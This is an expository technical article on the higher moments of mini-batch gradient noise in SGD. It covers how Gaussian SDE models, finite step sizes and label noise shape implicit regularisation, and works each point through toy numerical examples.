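# Higher moments of mini-batch gradient noise and the implicit regularisation of SGD

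## Mini-batch noise, its moments and the Gaussian model of SGD

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard way to train a neural network. Training means adjusting the network's parameters until its errors on a set of training examples are small. The training loss measures those errors as a single number. Its gradient points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so an algorithm can lower the loss by taking many small steps in the opposite direction. Computing the exact gradient requires a pass over every example. SGD instead computes the gradient on a small random sample, called a mini-batch, and steps against it.

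The gradient of a mini-batch differs slightly from the gradient of the full training set, and this error influences where training ends up. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, point out that networks trained with exact gradients, or with vanishingly small steps, do noticeably worse on new data, sometimes while fitting the training data better. Since about 2015, theorists have built mathematical models of the error to explain this. Most of these models keep the error's mean and covariance and assume that it otherwise follows a Gaussian distribution. Real mini-batch noise can be skewed, and it can produce extreme values far more often than a Gaussian would, a property called heavy tails. The higher moments of the noise describe these features, and researchers still disagree about them. Huang and Deng (2026), in their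 review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, describe the evidence for heavy tails as actively debated.

### The SGD update and its noise

Let x stand for the parameters, n for the number of training examples and ℓᵢ(x) for the loss on example i. The training loss L(x) is the average of the n single-example losses. At step k, SGD draws a batch of B examples and moves to

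x_{k+1} = x_k − η · (1/B) Σ_{i in batch} ∇ℓᵢ(x_k).

The number η is the learning rate, which sets the length of the step. The gradient noise ξ is the mini-batch gradient minus the gradient of the full training loss, at the same parameters. In terms of ξ the update reads

x_{k+1} = x_k − η∇L(x_k) − ηξ_k.

Every example has the same chance of selection, so the noise averages to zero. Its other properties depend entirely on how the single-example gradients spread around their mean. A very small dataset is enough to show this.

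Suppose a model has one parameter and five training examples, and at some parameter value the single-example gradients are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The full gradient is their mean, 2. A batch of one example then has gradient noise −1 with probability 4/5 and +4 with probability 1/5, so most batches give a slope that is too small, and the rest give one that is much too large. In a real dataset, the fifth example might be a mislabelled image or a sentence with a very rare word.

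### Variance, skewness, kurtosis and cumulants

The variance is the average of the squared noise, here (4·1 + 16)/5 = 4, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 2. Squaring removes the sign, so the variance does not measure how lopsided the noise is. Skewness measures this by dividing the average cube, (4·(−1) + 64)/5 = 12, by the cube of the standard deviation, which gives 12/8 = 1.5. Any symmetric distribution with a finite third moment has skewness zero.

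Fourth powers put still more weight on extreme values. Their average here is (4·1 + 256)/5 = 52, while a Gaussian with the same variance would have 3·4² = 48. The excess kurtosis is this difference divided by the square of the variance, or 4/16 = 0.25. A positive value usually means that extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian of equal variance.

Cumulants contain the same information as moments in a more convenient form. The first, κ₁, is the mean and κ₂ is the variance. For noise with mean zero, κ₃ is the average cube and κ₄ is the average fourth power minus 3κ₂². The toy dataset therefore has κ₂ = 4, κ₃ = 12 and κ₄ = 4. For a Gaussian, every cumulant from the third on is zero, so the higher cumulants measure how far a distribution is from Gaussian. The m-th cumulant of a sum of independent variables is the sum of their m-th cumulants. A Gaussian can't be corrected by adding only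 a nonzero κ₃, because any distribution with a nonzero cumulant past the second has infinitely many of them.

With d parameters, the noise is a vector. Its variance becomes a d × d covariance matrix, written Σ for a single example, with the variance of each coordinate on the diagonal and the covariances between coordinates elsewhere. The third cumulant becomes a d × d × d array, which has 10¹⁸ entries for a network with a million parameters. This size helps explain why theorists stop at the covariance. Şimşekli, Sagun and Gürbüzbalaban (2019) say in *A Tail-Index Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Noise in Deep Neural Networks* that researchers often assume Gaussian noise for mathematical convenience.

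### What a larger batch does to the noise

There is a better argument for the Gaussian than convenience, and it comes from averaging. The noise of a batch is the average of B single-example noises, the form it takes in *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) and in most of this literature. Suppose SGD draws the B examples independently, with replacement. Adding up B independent noises multiplies the m-th cumulant by B. Dividing the sum by B then divides the m-th cumulant by B^m, because an m-th cumulant scales like an m-th power. The result is

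κ_m(batch) = B · κ_m / B^m = κ_m / B^(m−1).

The variance falls as 1/B, the third cumulant as 1/B² and the fourth as 1/B³. The noise in a batch of two from the toy dataset follows this scaling. It is −1 with probability 16/25, +1.5 with probability 8/25 and +4 with probability 1/25, so its variance is 2, κ₃ is 3 and κ₄ is 0.5.

The variance and higher moments of mini-batch noise all shrink as the batch size B grows, so the shape of the noise distribution depends on how fast the higher moments shrink relative to the variance. Skewness falls as 1/√B and excess kurtosis as 1/B.

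| Batch size B | Variance | κ₃ | κ₄ | Skewness | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 | 1.06 | 0.125 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.047 | 0.00098 | 0.375 | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.0012 | 0.000004 | 0.15 | 0.0025 |

This is the central limit theorem in terms of cumulants. An average of many independent draws with finite variance approaches a Gaussian, but the approach can be slow. At B = 100 the toy noise still has a tenth of its original skewness, and a dataset with rarer and larger outliers would start with much higher skewness.

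Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues (2021), in *The Limiting Dynamics of SGD*, rely on the theorem for their model and name two of its conditions that SGD does not exactly meet. One is that examples are drawn independently. Practitioners usually shuffle the data and use every example once before repeating any, so the draws are weakly dependent. In the toy dataset, a batch of five drawn without replacement contains every example once, so it has no noise, but the formula for independent draws gives a variance of 4/5.

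The other condition is finite variance, which a heavy-tailed distribution may not have. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Often the probability of a value beyond t follows a power law, shrinking like t^(−α), where α is the tail index. Moments of order α and above are infinite. The central limit theorem still holds with an index of 3.5, where the variance and skewness are finite but the kurtosis is not, but it fails with an index of 1.5 because the variance is infinite.

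When single-example gradient noise has infinite variance, a generalised central limit theorem can apply, under which averages approach an α-stable distribution, a heavy-tailed relative of the Gaussian. Şimşekli and colleagues based their model on this theorem. If the single-example noises follow a symmetric α-stable distribution, averaging B of them multiplies the width by B^(1/α − 1) without changing the shape. For α = 1.5, a batch of eight halves the width of the noise. Noise with finite variance would shrink by a factor of about 2.8 and become more Gaussian.

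At fixed parameters, a finite dataset has finitely many per-example gradients, so every moment of the mini-batch noise is finite. A tail index below 2, which implies infinite variance, is therefore an idealisation. Its usefulness depends on how well a power law fits over the range of gradients that occur in training.

### The Gaussian SDE

The usual model of SGD replaces its discrete steps with a continuous path. A stochastic differential equation (SDE) describes a path under a steady push and a random jitter. The jitter comes from Brownian motion, written W_t: a continuous random path whose change over any time span s is Gaussian with mean zero and variance s, independent of what came before. The Gaussian SDE for SGD is

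dX_t = −∇L(X_t) dt + √(η/B) Σ(X_t)^(1/2) dW_t.

The dt term is the drift, which moves X down the gradient of the full loss. The dW_t term is the diffusion, which adds random noise. Brownian motion has equal variance in all directions, and the matrix square root Σ^(1/2) gives it the covariance of the gradient noise. One SGD step corresponds to η units of time, so X at time kη approximates x_k.

We can check the match by running the equation for one step. To leading order, the drift contributes −η∇L, which is SGD's mean step. The Brownian change has variance η, so the diffusion contributes noise with covariance (η/B)·Σ·η = η²Σ/B, which is the covariance of −ηξ. Li, Tai and E (2018), in *Stochastic Modified Equations and Dynamics of Stochastic Gradient Algorithms I*, derive the equation by matching these two moments. Lanconelli and Lauria (2022), in *A note on diffusion limits for stochastic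 gradient descent*, give the derivation line by line, and in one line they replace the actual noise with a Gaussian vector that has the same mean and covariance. Kunin and colleagues make the same replacement as an explicit assumption.

A Gaussian can be a poor approximation to the noise in a single step. In the toy dataset with η = 0.1 and B = 1, SGD moves the parameter by −0.1 with probability 0.8 and by −0.6 with probability 0.2. A Gaussian step with the same mean, −0.2, and standard deviation, 0.2, moves the parameter uphill about 16% of the time, which SGD never does at this point. It moves the parameter by −0.6 or beyond only about 2% of the time, compared with 20% for SGD. The algorithm that takes such Gaussian steps is called noisy gradient descent. It is full-batch gradient descent plus Gaussian noise with the covariance of the mini-batch noise.

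Defenders of the Gaussian model can point out that the derivation in *On the Generalization Benefit of Noise in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2020) requires it to be accurate only for the total change over many steps. If η is small, the parameters barely move during those steps, so the total noise is a sum of many draws from nearly the same distribution, and the cumulant calculation for a batch also applies across steps. In the toy example, the total noise over a hundred steps with a batch size of one has skewness of magnitude 0.15, the same as the noise from one batch of a hundred. The argument weakens as η grows, because the gradients then change before enough steps have accumulated.

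As in SGD, the strength of the noise in the equation can vary with direction and with the parameters. Earlier models often assumed one fixed noise level everywhere. *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) reports that, in these networks, noise that varies with the parameters gives a more accurate model. The learning rate η and batch size B enter the equation only through the ratio η/B, so multiplying both by the same factor leaves it unchanged. This cancellation, explained in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022), is the reasoning behind the linear scaling rule, which raises the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

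The Gaussian model omits the noise's third and higher cumulants, the discreteness of the steps and any dependence between batches. It also rules out sudden jumps, because a Brownian path is continuous and can leave a valley of the loss only by passing through every intermediate height. A Lévy-driven SDE uses a more general random process that can jump, which is why Şimşekli and colleagues proposed one for SGD.

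### Two meanings of "second-order"

Papers on this subject use "second-order" in two senses that are easy to confuse. In one, a second-order model of the noise keeps its first two moments, the mean and the covariance, as the Gaussian SDE does.

The other sense concerns accuracy. A continuous model is a weak approximation of order k if, over a fixed training time T, its expected outcomes differ from SGD's by at most a constant times η^k. In symbols, as in *Adaptive Methods through the Lens of SDEs* (2024), every test function g of at most polynomial growth has a constant C, independent of η, such that

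|E g(x_j) − E g(X_{jη})| ≤ C η^k for every step j up to T/η.

A test function turns the parameters into a number, for instance their squared distance from the starting point. "Weak" means the definition compares averages over many runs, so individual paths need not match. Halving η halves the error bound of an order-1 model and quarters that of an order-2 model.

The Gaussian SDE above is Li, Tai and E's order-1 model. Their order-2 model replaces L in the drift with L + (η/4)|∇L|², which corrects for the finite length of the steps, and leaves the diffusion term unchanged. A model can therefore be second-order accurate without including the noise's skewness or kurtosis, so the two senses of "order" have little to do with each other. The rest of the subject mainly uses the other sense, which refers to the two moments.

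### Implicit regularisation and flat minima

A large network usually has many parameter settings that fit its training data almost perfectly, but some do better than others on new data. Regularisation is a preference among these settings. It is explicit when the engineer adds a term to the loss, such as a penalty on large parameters, and implicit when the preference comes from the training procedure itself.

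*The Effect of Mini-Batch Noise on the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2026) analyses SGD with momentum, in which each step also carries over a fraction of the previous one. Averaged over one pass through the data, the mini-batch noise acts like an extra penalty proportional to η · tr Σ / B, where tr Σ is the sum of the noise variances of all the parameters. This implicit penalty makes training favour parameter values at which the examples have similar gradients. It involves only the covariance of the noise, so a Gaussian model can in principle reproduce it.

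Much of the literature describes the preference in terms of flat and sharp minima. Near a minimum, the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, determines how fast the loss rises in each direction. Its largest eigenvalue is called the sharpness. With one parameter and a loss of ½hx², moving 0.1 away from the minimum raises the loss by 0.005 if h = 1 and by 0.5 if h = 100. A long-standing and popular idea is that flat minima generalise better, meaning they do better on new data, because the learned function does not depend on getting the parameters exactly right.

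Sharpness is an imperfect proxy for performance on new data, though. Huang and Deng note that in networks with ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z, one can rescale the weights to change the curvature at will without changing the function. For example, suppose the network a·max(0, bz), with a and b positive, is trained to output 1 at z = 1, with loss ½(ab − 1)². Every pair with ab = 1 has zero loss and gives the same output for every input. The sharpness at such a pair is a² + b², which equals 2 at a = b = 1 and just over 100 at a = 10, b = 0.1. These two solutions perform equally well on new data despite their different sharpness. Sharpness still matters for training, because SGD updates the parameters, and the curvature of the loss with respect to them affects whether SGD stays at a minimum or leaves.

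### Same covariance, different noise

Suppose the five gradients of the toy dataset were 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2 instead of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. The mean is still 2 and the variance is still 4, but the skewness is −1.5 instead of 1.5. At this parameter value, the Gaussian SDE has the same drift and diffusion for both datasets, so it cannot distinguish them.

Li, Malladi and Arora attribute researchers' acceptance of the Gaussian model to the intuition that the benefit of SGD depends mainly on the covariance of its noise and not on the higher moments. They also construct a case where the higher moments do have an effect. The loss has a constant slope, and each example's gradient is a random count from a Poisson distribution with mean 1, whose cumulants are all equal. After any fixed number of examples, SGD's position follows a skewed distribution on a grid of points, while the Gaussian SDE with the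 same mean and covariance gives a smooth bell curve. However, a constant slope has no minima, so the example cannot show whether two noises with the same covariance ever lead a network to learn different solutions.

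## What the noise covariance and the step size already explain

When the learning rate is finite, the mean and covariance of the noise are enough to bias SGD towards flat regions and to let training drift slowly among solutions that already fit the data perfectly. One has to account for this before crediting an effect to skewness or heavy tails. A finite learning rate also causes some of the Gaussian SDE's worst errors, which would remain even if every mini-batch gradient were exactly Gaussian.

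### Finite steps and the modified loss

Full-batch gradient descent has no noise, but its step size still affects its path. With infinitely small steps, it would follow the gradient flow, the continuous path dX/dt = −∇L. A finite step continues in a straight line where the flow would bend. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, looked for a different loss whose flow passes through the points that gradient descent visits. Their method, backward error analysis, comes from the numerical study of differential equations.

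Let H be the Hessian. Over a time η, the flow moves the parameters by −η∇L + (η²/2)H∇L, plus terms of order η³. The H∇L term arises because the gradient changes along the way. A step of gradient descent is just −η∇L, so a flow that lands in the same place needs an extra velocity of −(η/2)H∇L. The gradient of |∇L|² is 2H∇L, so adding a penalty to the loss supplies exactly this velocity:

L + (η/4)|∇L|².

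This is the drift correction in Li, Tai and E's order-2 model. For the loss ½hx² with h = 1 and η = 0.1, each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 0.9. Over the same time, gradient flow multiplies x by 0.9048 on the original loss and by 0.9003 on the modified loss.

The penalty is zero wherever the gradient is zero, so it can't rank one exact minimum above another. Barrett and Dherin also note that it doesn't help gradient descent escape from a local minimum. It changes the path of training, and therefore which solution training reaches. In the two-parameter loss ½(ab − 1)² from the previous section, gradient flow keeps a² − b² constant, whereas each step of gradient descent multiplies it by 1 − η²(1 − ab)², which shrinks it until ab reaches 1. The flow on the modified loss shrinks it at the same rate, to this order in η. Among the solutions with ab = 1, a smaller difference between a²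 and b² means a smaller sharpness a² + b², so the finite steps lead to a flatter solution. Barrett and Dherin trained this model and found that larger learning rates led to solutions with smaller parameters.

### The penalty from mini-batches

Smith, Dherin and colleagues (2021), in *On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, extended the calculation to SGD. They assume that SGD splits the n training examples into m = n/B batches and uses each batch once per epoch, meaning one pass through the data. Let g_j and H_j be the gradient and Hessian of batch j at the start of the epoch. By the time SGD reaches batch j, the earlier batches have already moved the parameters, so the position at the end of the epoch is

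x_m = x_0 − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k + terms of order m³η³.

The first sum equals m∇L in any order, so to first order in η a whole epoch has no noise. The double sum does depend on the order. Averaged over all orders, each pair of batches appears equally often either way round, which gives half the sum over all pairs with k ≠ j:

½(m²H∇L − Σ_j H_j g_j).

The flow on L would produce the m²H∇L part by itself over the same time. The rest acts like a penalty on the squared gradients of the batches, (η/4m) Σ_j |g_j|². Smith and colleagues then average over the random composition of the batches and obtain

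L + (η/4)|∇L|² + [(n − B)/(n − 1)] · (η/4B) · tr Σ.

In the toy dataset with gradients 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the squared full gradient is 4 and tr Σ is 4. The total penalty is therefore 2η for a batch of one and η for a batch of all five. The dataset with gradients 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2, which has the opposite skewness, gives the same two penalties. The derivation doesn't require Gaussian noise, but it does require tr Σ to be finite, and Smith and colleagues note that the average penalty may not exist if the gradients are heavy-tailed.

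The penalty on tr Σ comes from sampling without replacement, because a batch that has already appeared can't appear again in the same epoch. If SGD drew every batch independently, the average of H_j g_k would be H∇L for any two different steps, and the same calculation would leave only (η/4)|∇L|². *Implicit regularisation in stochastic gradient descent* (2023) gives a version without averaging, in which each step follows the gradient flow on its own batch's loss plus η/4 times the squared norm of that batch's gradient.

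The formula by Smith and colleagues describes only the average over many runs, and its derivation assumes that ηn/B is small. In practice ηn/B is far from small. For example, CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so a batch size of 32 and a learning rate of 1/64 give ηn/B ≈ 24. The derivation doesn't justify using the formula at such settings, so the only support for it there is experimental.

Smith and colleagues trained a Wide-ResNet, an image classifier, on CIFAR-10 for 6,400 epochs. On the ordinary loss, the learning rate with the best test accuracy was 1/64, 16 times the rate with the best training accuracy. They then used a small learning rate of 1/512 and added the mean squared batch gradient to the loss as a penalty. Test accuracy rose, and the best penalty coefficient was also 1/64, the same as the best learning rate on the ordinary loss. With the penalty in the loss, the same learning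 rate was best for training and test accuracy. The mean squared batch gradient depends only on the mean and covariance of the gradients, so in this network these two moments appear to account for most of the benefit of large steps.

Smith and colleagues also tested the effect of the finite step separately from that of the SDE. They took N small steps on each batch before drawing the next one, and divided the learning rate by N. To first order in η this has the same Gaussian SDE as ordinary SGD, but the implicit penalty is N times smaller. With learning rates tuned for each N, the best test accuracy fell from 93.5% for ordinary SGD to 88.8% for N = 16. Both methods should have done about equally well if the ratio η/B in the SDE controlled generalisation on its own. The evidence comes from small image datasets, though, and Smith and colleagues leave open whether oscillations at very large learning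 rates also contribute.

### Label noise and the drift towards flat solutions

When a network fits every training example exactly under a squared loss, each example's gradient is zero. The full gradient and the mini-batch noise are therefore also zero, and SGD stops moving. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, studied label-noise SGD, which keeps moving because it adds a fresh random error to the target value of every example in the batch at each step.

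We again use the two-parameter model, with a target of 1 + δ, where δ is +σ or −σ with equal probability at each step. With r = 1 + δ − ab, SGD changes a by ηrb and b by ηra, which multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²r². Near the zero-loss curve ab = 1, the average of r² is about σ², so the difference shrinks by a fraction of about η²σ² per step, and a and b approach equal size. With η = 0.01, σ = 0.5 and a starting point of a = 2 and b = 0.5, 40,000 steps reduce a² − b² from 3.75 to about 1.4 and the sharpness from 4.25 to about 2.4, while the average loss hardly changes.

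The same drift appears in large networks. When a network has more parameters than examples, its zero-loss solutions typically form a continuous set, like the floor of a valley. Label noise pushes the parameters up the walls, and the gradient pulls them back. Because the gradient is nonlinear in the parameters, its average over these fluctuations is not zero. To leading order, this average equals the gradient of ½ tr(CH), where C is the covariance of the fluctuations and is held fixed in the differentiation. The average gradient has a component along the valley floor, where there is no restoring force, so its effect accumulates.

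For label noise, the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian. Steeper directions receive stronger noise but also a stronger pull back, so the fluctuations have the same variance, ησ²/(2B), in every steep direction. The drift then follows the gradient of a simple penalty,

(ησ²/4B) · tr H.

Blanc and colleagues proved that a zero-error solution attracts label-noise SGD exactly when it is a local minimum of this trace among the zero-error solutions. In one of their tests, SGD had to recover a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. Training error quickly reached zero with and without label noise. Test error stayed high without label noise, but with it fell to zero over a much longer time, which grew as 1/η².

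Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, removed the restriction to tiny learning rates. Their penalty is

−(σ²/2B) Σ_i log(1 − ηh_i/2),

where the h_i are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. For small η it reduces to the trace penalty. For larger η it weighs sharp directions more heavily than the trace does, and it grows without limit as the sharpness approaches 2/η. They started ResNet18, another image classifier, from two solutions that fit all of CIFAR-10's training images but reached only 76% and 48% test accuracy. Label-noise SGD left both for flatter solutions. From the better start it matched the accuracy of ordinary SGD with random initialisation, and from the worse one it came within 1%.

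Blanc and colleagues observe that SGD with label noise is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a dataset that contains every example twice, with targets y + δ and y − δ. Label noise is therefore the mini-batch noise of data that no model can fit exactly. It is special because its covariance is proportional to the Hessian. Damian and colleagues show that without this property the drift need not follow any fixed penalty, and they construct an example in which mini-batch SGD cycles forever.

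### Why only the covariance survives when steps are small

The drift along the valley moves the parameters by an amount of order η² per step, so it takes about 1/η² steps to move them a distance that does not shrink with η. Blanc and colleagues could follow the drift for only about η^(−1.6) steps, during which the trace falls by an amount of order η^0.4. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) describes the drift over the full 1/η² steps, for noise of any covariance.

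Their limit depends on the noise only through its covariance, and the cumulant rule from the previous section explains why. Consider the total noise over T/η² steps, first at a fixed parameter value. One step contributes ηξ, whose m-th cumulant is η^m κ_m. Adding up T/η² independent steps gives

(T/η²) · η^m κ_m = T η^(m−2) κ_m.

The variance (m = 2) stays at Tκ₂ however small η is, while the third cumulant shrinks in proportion to η and the fourth in proportion to η². As η goes to zero, the accumulated noise therefore becomes Brownian motion, whose distribution does not depend on the shape of the individual steps' distribution. Li, Wang and Arora combine this with Katzenberger's 1991 theorem on processes that a strong force holds close to a surface. They prove that SGD's position after T/η² steps converges in distribution to the solution of an SDE on the set of minimisers. In the proof,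 the noise at each parameter value is drawn from a finite list of vectors, as with a finite dataset, so its variance is finite.

The noise covariance affects which minima SGD moves toward. Label noise drives SGD along the valley toward minima with a smaller Hessian trace. Noise of equal strength in all directions drives it toward minima where the product of the Hessian's nonzero eigenvalues is small, and also makes the parameters wander randomly along the valley.

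These preferences can improve predictions on new data. Li, Wang and Arora consider a linear rule with p coefficients, of which only s are nonzero, and write each coefficient as u² − v². For inputs of ±1, the Hessian trace is proportional to the sum of all u² + v², so the zero-loss solution with the smallest trace is the one with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Label-noise SGD then recovers the correct rule from on the order of s·ln p examples, while gradient descent started from very large parameters needs a number proportional to p. *Simplicity Bias via Global Convergence of Sharpness Minimization* (2024) proves a similar guarantee in its own setting, where label-noise SGD comes within ε of the smallest possible trace in on the order of log(1/ε)/η² steps.

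The small-η limit does not rule out effects from higher moments in practice, because at a fixed learning rate the third cumulant is small relative to the variance but not zero. A later section covers its effect on the average path. In the limit, SGD also stays inside a single valley, because under general conditions a jump to another valley takes a number of steps exponential in 1/η.

### A finite-step error that has nothing to do with noise shape

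If the Gaussian SDE gives a wrong answer at a practical learning rate, it is tempting to blame the Gaussian noise. Ignashin, Radovskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Why SGD is not Brownian Motion*, give a one-parameter model in which the continuous time is at fault. Each mini-batch has the loss

L₀ + Gθ + ½Hθ²,

where the slope G and the curvature H are independent random numbers that change from batch to batch. G has mean zero and variance d, which here is not the number of parameters. H has mean λ and variance Γ. Both variances refer to whole mini-batches, so they already include the factor 1/B.

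SGD replaces θ by (1 − ηH)θ − ηG. Let V be the average of θ², which equals the variance once the mean has decayed to zero. Squaring the update and averaging gives

V_next = [(1 − ηλ)² + η²Γ] V + η²d.

If the factor in square brackets is below one, V settles at

V = ηd / (λ(2 − ηλ) − ηΓ).

The Gaussian SDE for the same model has drift −λθ and a noise variance of d + Γθ². Its variance settles at

V = ηd / (2λ − ηΓ).

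The SDE's denominator lacks the term −ηλ², which comes from squaring the mean step −ηλθ. In continuous time, the mean movement over an instant is infinitesimal, so its square vanishes and only the squared noise remains. In SGD, the squared mean step and the noise variance per step are both of order η², so dropping only the first is inconsistent. With λ = 1 and η = 0.5, the effect of dropping it ranges from mild to severe.

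| Curvature variance Γ | Factor multiplying V per step | Variance of SGD | Variance of the Gaussian SDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.33d | 0.25d |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5d | 0.33d |
| 3.5 | 1.125 | grows without limit | 2d |

At Γ = 1, the SDE underestimates SGD's variance by a third. At Γ = 3.5, SGD's variance grows by 12.5% per step, while the SDE's variance settles at a modest value.

The formula for V uses only the means and variances of G and H. Ignashin and colleagues take both to be Gaussian, but coin flips with the same variances would give the same V, and so does noisy gradient descent. A gap between SGD and the Gaussian SDE in an experiment therefore doesn't show that higher moments matter, unless noisy gradient descent shows the gap as well.

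Ignashin and colleagues also looked for the error in a small language model with 6.6 million parameters. They started 50 SGD runs from one trained solution and measured how far the runs spread along the 20 sharpest directions. The SDE underestimated the spread, and more so as the learning rate rose from 0.001 to 0.01, while the discrete formula stayed close to the measurements. They fitted the overall noise strength only at the lowest learning rate, so the agreement at the higher rates is a prediction rather than a fit. The result covers only the neighbourhood of one solution, where a quadratic loss is a fair approximation.

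### The instability at curvature 2/η

Without noise, the toy model is gradient descent on ½λθ², which multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ at each step. If λ is larger than 2/η, this factor is below −1, so θ changes sign and grows in magnitude at every step. At η = 0.1, the limit on λ is 20. When a network is trained with full-batch gradient descent, its largest Hessian eigenvalue typically rises to about 2/η and then stays near that value, a behaviour known as the edge of stability.

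The Gaussian SDE has no such limit, because the drift −λθ always points back to the minimum and never overshoots. Adding the penalty (η/4)|∇L|² doesn't create a limit, since it only strengthens this pull. Both models leave out the higher powers of ηλ in an expansion of SGD's behaviour, which is no longer safe at the edge of stability, where ηλ is about 2.

Batch noise lowers the limit. Suppose the curvature varies between batches with a variance of cλ²/B, where c measures how much single examples disagree about the curvature. Setting the denominator of SGD's variance to zero gives a threshold of

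λ = 2 / (η(1 + c/B)).

When c equals B, the threshold is half that of full-batch gradient descent. Above that threshold, the variance across many runs diverges, although typical runs may stay bounded. A later section covers how this kind of curvature noise creates heavy tails.

### When the SDE fails in normalised networks

The squared mean step also matters in networks with normalisation layers. These layers rescale signals so that multiplying the vector x of the weights before them by a constant leaves the output unchanged. The loss is then constant along the direction of x, so every mini-batch gradient is perpendicular to x, and each gradient step lengthens x by Pythagoras' theorem. Practitioners counteract this growth with weight decay, which shrinks x by a small fraction ημ per step.

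Li, Malladi and Arora derive a condition for the SDE from this balance. In SGD, weight decay removes about 2ημ|x|² from the squared length per step, and the gradient adds η² times the squared mini-batch gradient, whose average is |∇L|² + tr Σ/B. Once the length has settled, the averages satisfy

2μ|x|² = η(|∇L|² + tr Σ/B) for SGD,

2μ|x|² = η · tr Σ/B for the Gaussian SDE.

SGD and the SDE can agree on the length of the weights, the size of the gradient and the strength of the noise only if the squared full gradient, |∇L|², is small compared with the noise variance, tr Σ/B. If the SDE's averages are all within a factor C of SGD's, the two equations imply that |∇L|² is at most (C² − 1) tr Σ/B. For agreement within 10%, |∇L|² can be at most 21% of the noise variance.

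This is a necessary condition, so a network that meets it may still differ from the SDE in other ways. One can check it by measuring gradients during ordinary training. The condition also explains why the linear scaling rule breaks down for large batches. As B grows, tr Σ/B shrinks until the full gradient is no longer negligible beside it, whatever the skewness or kurtosis of the noise.

### Repairing the finite-step error with two moments

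Schmid and Murray (2026), in *Stochastic learning flow*, published equations in November 2026 that keep the missing term. They follow the mean m and covariance C of the parameters over many runs of SGD from the same starting point. The mean descends an effective loss,

L(m) + ½ tr(C H(m)),

where the gradient treats C as fixed. This is the force behind the label-noise drift, now for any source of fluctuations. The covariance has its own equation. For the toy model of Ignashin and colleagues it reads

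C′ + (η/2)C″ = −2λC + η(λ² + Γ)C + ηd,

with primes for time derivatives. The C″ term corrects for describing discrete steps in continuous time. Setting the left side to zero gives exactly the variance of SGD, including its divergence at Γ = 3.5. With Γ = d = 0, the right side changes sign at λ = 2/η, so the equations also contain the instability that the Gaussian SDE lacks.

Schmid and Murray neglect the third and higher cumulants of the parameter distribution to obtain a closed pair of equations. This differs from assuming that the gradient noise is Gaussian. Gaussian noise can produce a non-Gaussian parameter distribution when its strength varies across parameter space, and skewed noise can average out over many small steps to give a nearly Gaussian one.

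They tested the equations on networks small enough to train hundreds of times. In a linear network with eight parameters, the equations predicted the learning curves much better than gradient flow did, especially for large learning rates and small batches. The second network was a classifier with 4,753 parameters that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Over 200 steps, the predicted mean matched the average of 256 runs to within sampling error. The predicted total variance was within 10% of the measured one at low and intermediate noise, a range over which the variance changed a hundredfold. Leaving out the covariance increased the error in the mean by about 13% in the noisiest of these settings, so even there the fluctuations had only a modest effect on the average path.

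The predictions became less accurate with smaller batches. In the linear network, the equations overestimated the peak variance, and the overestimate grew with the third moment of the parameter distribution. In the classifier, Schmid and Murray estimated a tail index from the losses of the different runs. The error in the predicted variance grew as this index fell towards 2, the threshold for infinite variance. At a batch size of 32, some runs diverged.

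## The step at which the Gaussian model drops the higher moments

Li, Tai and E proved that the Gaussian SDE approximates SGD well at small learning rates, even when the noise in each step is far from Gaussian. Skewness and kurtosis drop out where the proof compares a single step of SGD with the SDE. The proof matches the mean and covariance of that step but needs only an upper bound on the third moment, which skewed and symmetric noise can both satisfy.

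### Matching one step

Start SGD and the SDE at the same point. Let SGD take one step while the SDE runs for a time η, and write Δ for the change in SGD and Δ̃ for the change in the SDE. With one parameter, the moments of the SGD step are

E Δ = −ηL′,

E Δ² = η²(L′² + Σ/B),

E Δ³ = −η³(L′³ + 3L′Σ/B + κ₃/B²),

where L′ is the slope of the loss and κ₃ is the third cumulant of a single example's gradient. The SDE with the drift correction from the order-2 model has the same first two moments, up to errors of order η³. Its third moment is −η³(L′³ + 3L′Σ/B) to leading order, which lacks the κ₃ term. In the toy dataset with gradients 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, at η = 0.1 and B = 1, the average cube of the step is −0.044 for SGD and about −0.032 for the SDE.

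The proof requires no comparison of these two numbers, only that the averages of |Δ|³ and |Δ̃|³ each be at most a constant times η³. An SGD step is η times a gradient, so any noise with a finite third absolute moment meets this condition. The Gaussian model loses the third and higher moments at this step of the proof.

### From one step to a whole run

To get from one step to a whole training run, Li, Tai and E replace SGD with the SDE one step at a time. Each hybrid path follows SGD for the first j steps and the SDE for the rest of the training time T, so j = 0 gives the pure SDE and j = T/η gives pure SGD. Neighbouring hybrids differ in a single step, so the difference between SGD and the SDE is a sum of T/η single-step differences.

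Let u(x) be the average final value of the test function when the SDE starts at x and runs for the remaining time. One hybrid begins this last stretch at x + Δ and its neighbour at x + Δ̃. A Taylor expansion of the average of u(x + Δ) − u(x + Δ̃) gives

u′ · (E Δ − E Δ̃) + ½u″ · (E Δ² − E Δ̃²) + remainder.

The first two terms are of order η³ because the moments match, and the remainder is of order η³ because of the bound on the cubes. Adding up these differences over T/η steps gives an error of order η², as an order-2 weak approximation requires.

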